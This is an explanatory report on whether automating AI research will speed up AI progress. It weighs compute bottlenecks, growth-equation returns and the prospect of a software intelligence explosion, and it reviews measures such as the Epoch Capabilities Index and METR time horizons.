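Labour can replace compute when researchers do extra work to avoid wasteful experiments. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five work, and a full test of each uses one unit of compute, so testing them all uses 100 units. The team could instead try every idea on a tiny model, using a hundredth of the compute, and fully test only those that look promising. If all five good ideas and 15 bad ones look promising, the team finds the same five using 21 units. It has to write and analyse 120 experiments instead of 100, but it finds nearly five times as many good ideas per unit of compute.

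Companies already screen ideas like this, so AI contributes only what it adds to current practice. Agents could write small tests that nobody had time for, watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. Better research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, would save more computing power. The Forethought note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

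The note also argues that elasticities from other industries are a poor guide. They range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between two and 100 times today's pace. But economists typically measured them in data where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and where workers didn't become smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test ideas on much smaller models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test its ideas on a machine a thousandth of the size. As AI methods become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments at a given level of capability.

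Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. This estimate rests partly on an intuition that a ceiling below a tenfold speedup is implausible, because unlimited superhuman researchers would surely find ways to speed up software progress by more than that. People who believe in a hard compute limit don't share this intuition, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

**Slower companies.** A thought experiment approaches the question from the other direction. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power:

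| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above the median | Like a frontier company's | All world-class |

SlowCorp gets a year's worth of computing power to use in its week. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

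Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year, or five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing so much labour slows progress tenfold, gaining even more labour should speed it up by at least a similar factor, and their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

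The constant-elasticity formula may explain this. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, a company with a fiftieth of the labour is about 25 times slower, while one with 50 times the labour is only 1.96 times as fast. Companies would end up near the point where labour and computing power are balanced if they kept buying whichever helped more. Greenblatt and Lifland accept this in principle and compare it to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but having 100 times as much hardly helps. They doubt it makes much difference for AI. Computing power for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without research settling into one narrow balance, and companies can't hire researchers who think 50 times as fast at any salary.

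Their reply is a good reason to doubt an extreme limit close to the current level of labour. It is weaker evidence for a factor of 20, because that number comes from intuition about companies nobody has seen.

### The case for a hard limit

Researchers who run these experiments tend to take the compute limit seriously. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, multiplying the labour by 900. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies.

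Most of the five named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Their estimates, converted into speedups, were:

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5× to 10× |
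| 5 | No estimate | 3× to 10× |

The ranges for overall progress arise mostly because researchers gave different answers for different periods. The fourth researcher thought three years of progress would take about four months, but ten years of progress would still take three or four years.

All of these speedups are far smaller than 900. Forethought summarises them as 2 to 20 times the usual pace, which corresponds to raising 900 to a power of about 0.10 to 0.44. Both Anthropic's 0.19 and Greenblatt's 0.40 fall inside that range. The comparison slightly understates the effect of labour, because 30 copies of a researcher don't get 30 times as much done as one.

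The researchers disagreed most about how far they could shrink experiments. One thought that running them at the smallest useful scale would make the experimental part of a project only 5% faster, while another thought it would be ten times as fast. Some methods work only on large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-2 although it works well on GPT-3. If the small test in the earlier example missed two of the five good ideas for this reason, the team would still find about three times as many good ideas per unit of compute as with full tests alone. But it would never find the other two, which might be the most important.

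Avoiding bugs might save less than it seems. Researchers usually remove bugs at small scale before an expensive run, so bugs already waste little time in the largest experiments. One interviewee doubted that near-perfect experimental design would be much better than what competent researchers already do.

Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small, unrepresentative sample. They were guessing about a situation far from their experience, and they spoke before coding agents became common. Their account of where experiments lose time is therefore more useful than their numerical estimates.

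The AI Futures Project includes the same limit in its forecast. In its model, better coding helps less and less because an AI company runs short of compute for experiments. Accounting for this compute delayed the forecast of a superhuman AI coder by about a year. Once AI can do all the coding, most further gains have to come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. The forecasters note that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also shift to research that needs fewer chips, but the model leaves out this shift.

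### Tasks that stay with people

Research may have bottlenecks other than compute. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research in any field as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. The pace depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. Jones calls this last factor θ and sets it at −1 in his main examples, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

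In those examples, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the research budget. If machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks but took on no new ones, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the machines' third of the cost makes research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the savings on more people for the remaining tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5 (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

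The results change a lot when AI also takes over tasks from people:

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7× | 2.25× |
| 25% | 2.5× | 4× |
| 50% | 4.1× | 9× |
| 90% | 14× | 225× |
| All | 22.5× | No limit |

In this model, research can't speed up tenfold until AI has taken over slightly more than half of people's tasks, however productive the AI is. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks and becomes ten times as productive as before, research is 14 times as fast, far below the ceiling of 225. The last few human tasks limit the pace a great deal because everything else has to wait for them.

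Anthropic's automation index doesn't fit directly into this table because a person still supervises and approves the work when Claude leads a task, whereas Jones's machines do the whole task. That human work could remain a bottleneck even if it takes very little time.

Jones argues that strong bottlenecks are normal in research. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a θ of about −1 in the median field, although it looked at how people combine with each other in teams, not with machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. He expects bottlenecks to be weakest in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and strongest where experiments are a large share, such as drug development.

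Agents could in principle do every task that researchers do at a computer, but the experiments would still need chips. Suppose a company spends half of its research budget on experiments and half on staff, and θ is −1. If AI did all the staff's work perfectly and for free, research would be twice as fast with the same chips. If the company could also spend the saved salaries on chips, research would be four times as fast as before.

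In practice, agents need chips too. Greenblatt and Lifland assume AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its AI researchers. If a company diverted a fifth of its experiment compute to agents, Greenblatt's formula implies research would slow by about 10%, so the agents would have to add more than 20% to the company's effective labour to make up for the slowdown.

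## Why rising automation may only keep progress at its current pace

AI companies have improved their models quickly for years, but they have also hired many more researchers and bought many more chips in that time. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research input just to maintain its pace. As growth in hiring and chip purchases slows, automation may only make up for the shortfall. AI's share of the work would then rise every year while models kept improving at the old rate.

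### The growth equation

The economist Charles I. Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that makes this argument precise. (He isn't the Jones who modelled research as a set of tasks.) Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to AI. Without its constant, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI research it can stand for the efficiency of training methods, so A doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. R is research input, which combines labour and experiment compute.

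The exponent λ describes how much growth increases when more research goes on at once. If λ is 1, twice the research input gives twice the growth. λ may be lower, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the same team produces half as much growth once technology is twice as advanced.

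For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the steady rate:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The size of R doesn't appear in this formula. A company with ten times the research input of its rival will have better methods, but if both companies' inputs grow at the same rate, their methods will eventually improve at the same rate. Similarly, help from AI affects the steady rate only if it keeps growing, however large it already is.

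Economists call λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times technology doubles each time research input doubles.

### More automation at the same pace

Imagine a company for which λ and β are both 1. Its research input has doubled every year through hiring and new chips, so its methods have become twice as efficient every year. Then hiring and chip purchases slow until together they supply only half a doubling a year, or growth of 1.41 times, and AI supplies the other half.

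| Years since the slowdown | Input from staff and chips | AI's multiplier | Total research input | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 1 | 2× |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4× | 2 | 2× |
| 2 | 2 | 2× | 4 | 2× |
| 4 | 4 | 4× | 16 | 2× |
| 6 | 8 | 8× | 64 | 2× |

If the company lost its AI after six years, its research would immediately slow to an eighth of its pace. Its staff could truthfully report that AI speeds up their work enormously, and any index of automation would probably have risen every year. But the company's methods still double in efficiency every year, as they did before AI contributed anything.

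AI's multiplier also has to keep growing. If it stayed at eight, research input would double only every two years, and the yearly gain in efficiency would gradually fall from 2 times to 1.41 times.

### A speedup that fades

In a second example, hiring and chip purchases don't slow, and research input continues to double every year. The company then adopts a new model that doubles its research input overnight, on top of the usual growth. The pace of progress doubles immediately, but the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. At any later time, its pace is twice the old pace, divided by the factor by which its methods are ahead of where they would have been without the new model.

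| Years after the boost | Efficiency compared with the old path | Pace compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.33× |
| 2 | 1.75× | 1.14× |
| 3 | 1.88× | 1.07× |
| Long run | 2× | 1× |

By the time the company's methods are nearly twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, the speedup has almost gone. The company keeps a lead worth one year of progress, but the lead stops growing. More generally, multiplying input once by m speeds up progress by m^λ at first and eventually leaves technology m^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

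A company that measured its pace a few months after the boost would find a real speedup, but it would not last without further boosts. If better models doubled the company's research input every year, on top of the doubling from staff and chips, its methods would eventually become four times as efficient each year instead of twice, and AI would be speeding up progress in the lasting sense.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

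In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for industries in which a constant number of researchers had produced constant growth. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They calculated how many highly educated workers the main semiconductor firms' research spending could have paid for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at roughly the same rate. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. Under other industry-wide ways of counting the spending, it fell by a factor of 8 to 26.

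Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and more than 85% of the individual firms they studied. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Their main calculations set λ at 1, so any duplicated work would look like ideas getting harder to find. But the researchers point out that research productivity would still be falling if they halved the growth in research effort to allow for duplication.

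Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat steady exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, and it shouldn't be surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't weaken the argument about pace. People measure AI progress in doublings too, so a company that wants to keep doubling at the same rate also needs more research effort each time.

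Research productivity can fall even when returns to research are high, though. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so the steady-rate formula gives an r of about 5 for Moore's law. For the US economy, Epoch AI reports an estimate of 0.32 from the later published version of the same study and 0.25 from its own replication attempt. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but extra research achieved far more in chips. Bloom and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that a steady pace needs growing input, but it doesn't settle what would happen if technology could supply that input itself.

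### How fast have AI companies' inputs grown?

AI companies have expanded their research much faster than the chip industry did. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022 and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. At that rate, staff would grow 18-fold in about three and a half years. Meanwhile, training methods for language models became about three times as efficient each year.

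Ho and Whitfill combine staff and compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula. They give compute a weight of 0.67, because they estimate that about two-thirds of research money goes on it. Expressed as continuous growth rates, the figures are 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, so

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

Research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and efficiency about threefold. On these figures, companies got roughly one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of input, as in the two invented examples.

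The true return could be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from academics, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improved at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is weak.

The same figures show how much AI would have to add if the other inputs slowed. The table uses illustrative growth rates and treats uplift as extra labour.

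| Yearly growth in staff | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in uplift needed to hold the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 3.7× | None |
| 1.5× | 3× | 2.3× |
| None | 3.7× | 2.3× |
| 2.3× | 2× | 3.4× |
| None | 2× | 8× |

Slower growth in computing power is especially hard to offset, because compute has twice the weight of labour in this formula. Even if all of today's estimated uplift of 1.5 to 3 had arrived in a single year, it would have had roughly the same effect as one year of hiring. If the company then stopped hiring, uplift would have to more than double every year to compensate.

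Spending has shown little sign of slowing sharply so far. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so experiment compute may have grown more slowly. OpenAI's threefold growth is also a little below Ho and Whitfill's earlier figure, although the two estimates may not cover the same costs.

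At Anthropic, then, AI's contribution seems to be adding to rapid growth in spending on chips. That is a problem for the simplest version of the argument that automation will only keep progress at its current pace, which depends on growth in the older inputs already slowing.

The argument may matter more later in the decade. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion in two years and $2.6 trillion in three. A company with 2,000 researchers that increased that number 2.3-fold every year would employ well over 100,000 after five years. Neither growth rate can last long, and if uplift from AI is still growing when they fall, it may only make up for the slower growth in spending and staff.

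### When AI supplies its own research input

The main reply is that companies can add AI researchers much faster than human ones. Human experts take a long time to train, but a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips to run it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the computing power used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. When methods become more efficient, the same chips can run more copies, and those copies can look for further improvements.

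The first automated researchers might add less labour than the same number of human experts. If a model needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But later efficiency gains would reduce the thinking time needed.

In the growth equation, this means that research input depends on the level of technology. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

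growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than β (r > 1), and slows down if λ is smaller (r < 1). Forethought calls acceleration on a fixed stock of chips a "software intelligence explosion", because it comes only from better methods.

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the work required. The arithmetic implies infinitely many doublings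 within eight months, though physical limits would prevent this.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress can be dramatic for a year even if r is below 1. With r at 0.7, the five doublings make AI methods about 30 times as good in less than a year, because Forethought assumes that a huge automated workforce has already made the first doubling very fast.

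### How high are the returns?

Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software. They compare how fast it improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 |

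Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. Stockfish's developers test every proposed change, so there is a record of how much the program improved and how many tests that took. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, which puts it about one standard error below the threshold of 1. For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of published authors, and none of those estimates is significantly different from 1. The plausible range for computer vision, for example, is 0.8 to 2.4.

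Several of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a chip can run, but the computer vision estimate measures how much compute training takes, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a model needs.

Forethought raises the estimates to about 1–4 because they leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. It then lowers the range to about 0.5–2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the result across the threshold. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields, so the two organisations don't provide independent evidence.

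**Fixed computing power** is the most serious objection. All of the estimates come from periods when researchers had more and more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from the extra compute. Labour has a weight of only about a third in Ho and Whitfill's formula. If AI labour grew but experiment compute didn't, research input would grow only a third as fast as labour, and r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. This is equivalent to dividing the effective return by three, which lowers the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5 and Ho and Whitfill's own figure for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.3.

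If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the Cobb-Douglas formula implies, research eventually depends on compute alone, and no value of r would be high enough.

Forethought replies that better methods also let experiments use less compute, though this removes much of the penalty only if small experiments are informative enough. Forethought also concedes that new chips may have made easy discoveries possible at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, those discoveries would run out, and returns could fall faster than in the past.

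Training time could also slow the loop, since each new generation of models may take months to train. But a company could use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If its methods became 30 times as efficient, it could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

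Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the growth equation works at such speeds. Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it would predict unlimited progress in five minutes. The equation also treats better AI as more AI, although a company might gain much more from smarter researchers than from extra copies of the same ones. The first problem would make real progress slower than the equation predicts, but the second could make it slower or faster.

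### Faster progress without an explosion

Automation could permanently speed up progress even if r is too low for an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming that AI does all AI R&D and that computing power keeps growing at a constant rate.

The first is that the research workforce grows faster. Today it grows at the rate of hiring, which Davidson calls gL. After automation, it grows at γ × gC, where gC is the growth rate of computing power and γ is the rate at which extra training compute makes AI researchers more productive. The size of this effect depends on α, the weight of labour in research.

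The second is feedback from better methods to better researchers. Davidson measures it with r_cog, the returns to cognitive work alone. If r_cog is 0.5, each 1% improvement in AI methods leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so the feedback doubles the pace. In general, the feedback multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − r_cog), which is 1.25 when r_cog is 0.2 and 10 when it is 0.9. When r_cog reaches 1, the formula no longer applies because progress doesn't settle at a steady rate.

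With Davidson's quick best guesses, methods improve 3.3 times as fast. He assumes that half of AI progress comes from better methods and half from growing compute, so overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a smaller effect. If labour has a weight of one third, r_cog is about 0.32, and the feedback multiplies the pace by about 1.46. If γ is 1, faster growth in the workforce adds another factor of 1.13. Methods would then improve about 1.65 times as fast, and AI overall about 1.3 times as fast. Reasonable inputs can therefore produce anything from a modest speedup to a doubling, and the result is most sensitive to them when r_cog is close to 1.

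Davidson's two factors cover only the lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate would also jump when a large AI workforce first joined the research. That jump could be much bigger than the lasting change, but it would fade, as in the second example.

### What experts expect

Toner and colleagues found no consensus at the Georgetown workshop on whether AI progress would speed up or level off. People with strong views fell mainly into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The workshop report describes four:

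- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress soon overcomes any bottlenecks. The productivity boost might go from 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the improvements are too small to keep the loop going, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** Activities that AI can't do, such as devising whole research programmes, limit the pace, and people stay closely involved.
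- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over old tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

Rising automation is compatible with all four, at least at first. Participants on each side could also explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. In mid-2025, for example, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that companies would soon fix. When AI took over more tasks, the person expecting slow progress could reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

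Despite these disagreements, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

### Telling "keeping pace" from "speeding up"

Even an accurate measure of automation can't show whether AI is speeding up progress or only keeping it at its current pace. An outsider would also need to know how fast staff, experiment compute, AI's uplift and the efficiency of methods were each growing. If uplift rises while hiring or chip growth slows and the pace of progress stays the same, AI is maintaining that pace. If progress gets faster, stays faster for several years and tracks the growth in uplift, AI is probably speeding it up.

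A small speedup would be hard to detect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If AI had contributed nothing a year earlier, a 13% fall over that year in the pace of progress without AI would cancel out that gain.

A one-off speedup may also fade. Efficiency that triples each year doubles about every seven and a half months. If λ and β are both 1, a one-off doubling of the pace would shrink to 1.33 times the old pace after seven and a half months and to 1.14 times after about 15 months. Keeping the pace doubled for two years would therefore require repeated boosts or higher returns than these values imply.

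The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This is hard to reconcile with AI only keeping progress at its previous pace at that company. Some of the speedup could still be temporary, since one year is short and Anthropic's staff received several better models during it. The speedup is also close to the lasting one that Davidson expects only after full automation, although people still direct the research. Either some of it will fade, or AI contributes more before full automation than his estimate suggests.

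In an explosion, each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the last, even if staff and computing power had stopped growing. A pause in chip growth would therefore make an explosion easier to detect. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, currently the largest, until the second half of 2027, according to its *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But that limit would provide only a weak test, because companies can still add computing power by using more sites.

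Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which a company would randomly assign its researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much each researcher improved the company's methods. If those with little computing power did nearly as well as those with more, fixed computing power would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. They also suggest testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few organisations have enough chips to do that at the frontier.

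## Measuring the pace of progress itself

Finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring the models themselves in the same way over several years. Researchers mainly use four measures, and "twice as fast" means something different on each.

| Measure | One unit | "Twice as fast" means |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | A doubling of the computing power that older methods would need | Each doubling takes half as long |
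| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A point, which is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) | Twice as many points a year, if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale |
| Time horizon | A minute of human working time, or a doubling | Usually that each doubling takes half as long |
| Pretraining loss | A fall of 0.01 in a model's average prediction error | Twice the fall per year, although falls get harder near an unknown minimum |

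### How each measure works

To measure **effective compute**, researchers compare how much computing power old and new methods need for the same result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public example, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The target is a loss of 3.28 (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, training time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain. The hardware and the target stay the same, so all of that gain, about five doublings, comes from better methods.

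People probably produced most of it, perhaps with AI's help. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version, and the best made training only about 1.5% faster.

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and METR warns that methods for training it may differ greatly from those that matter for models a thousand times as large. Researchers usually can't run a full comparison at the frontier, because matching today's models with old methods could take more chips than any company has, so they have to extrapolate from smaller runs. A doubling of effective compute is still a well-defined unit, but one doubling may add much more ability than another.

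Counting chips alone would miss much of the progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations. If that is right, training most of the 2026 models took less than five times as much computing power as training GPT-4.

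**The Epoch Capabilities Index** deals with the problem that different models have taken different tests. A simple average would reward a model for taking easy ones. Epoch AI instead looks for the values of each model's capability, and of each benchmark's difficulty and steepness, that best explain all the scores together:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

If the steepness is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better should score 88%. The formula therefore counts the rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as the rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, so the index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. The index also has no natural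 zero, so GPT-5's score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

METR estimates a model's **time horizon** by fitting a curve to its success rate on a set of tasks, mostly in software, against the logarithm of the time each task takes skilled humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out between those two models.

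The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger in hours than all earlier progress combined. But it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than nine between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5, so on that scale the release looks like a few good months of progress rather than a revolution.

**Pretraining loss** measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. At each token (a word or a piece of one), researchers record the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. The loss can't reach zero on real text because some tokens, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, can't be predicted with certainty.

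### One series, three trends

Whether progress seems to be speeding up can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the invented example below, a company releases five models, six months apart.

| Model | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 hour | 12% |
| B | 105 | 2 hours | 27% |
| C | 110 | 4 hours | 50% |
| D | 115 | 8 hours | 73% |
| E | 120 | 16 hours | 88% |

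All three columns describe the same models, but the pace of progress differs in each. On the index, progress is steady at ten points a year. In hours, it accelerates, because each model adds twice as much as the one before. On the benchmark, the gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points, so progress speeds up and then slows down.

No experiment can establish which column is right, because nobody has a unit of general ability to check them against. An economist might prefer hours, since employers pay for time, but a model that can do 16-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as intelligent as one that can do eight-hour tasks.

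Changing the scale can make a gradual acceleration disappear, but not a sudden change in speed. Plotting doublings instead of hours, for example, can turn a smooth curve into a straight line. If progress changed speed in a particular month, the bend would appear on any smooth scale, although its size would vary. In practice, researchers often have so few models to plot that they struggle to tell a bend from a curve.

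### The acceleration of 2024

ECI scores began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that each had the highest score when released. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The size and date of the speedup are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates put the speedup between 1.3 and 3.1 times and its start between March 2023 and August 2024. METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

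Automated research is a poor explanation for this, because in April 2024 Anthropic's launch of Claude Code was still ten months away. The likelier cause is reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of trend to four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out that progress is still accelerating.

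OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's data, in September 2024, after the whole range of likely dates for the bend. Reasoning models could still explain the bend, because Epoch AI's original method required its two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the method would have to extend the upper line back in time to meet the lower one, which would place the bend too early.

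A breakdown by company also supports the explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that the 2024 speedup appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. If so, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration would have the same cause as OpenAI's in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. However, the data for a single company are sparse, and similar accelerations can have different causes.

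Across the industry, the best released models showed no second acceleration up to March 2026. Epoch AI's highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro seven months later. That is about 15 points a year, almost exactly the rate since April 2024.

### Limits of the tests

Benchmarks stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely exhausted by the time of GPT-4. An index like the ECI can continue by adding harder tests, but a few badly written questions in the old ones can still change a strong model's rating a lot. The index's formula gives a rise from 95% to 97% more than six times the weight of a rise from 50% to 52%.

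METR's time horizon ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee reports that the confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Compared with the central estimate for Opus 4.5, that range covers everything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

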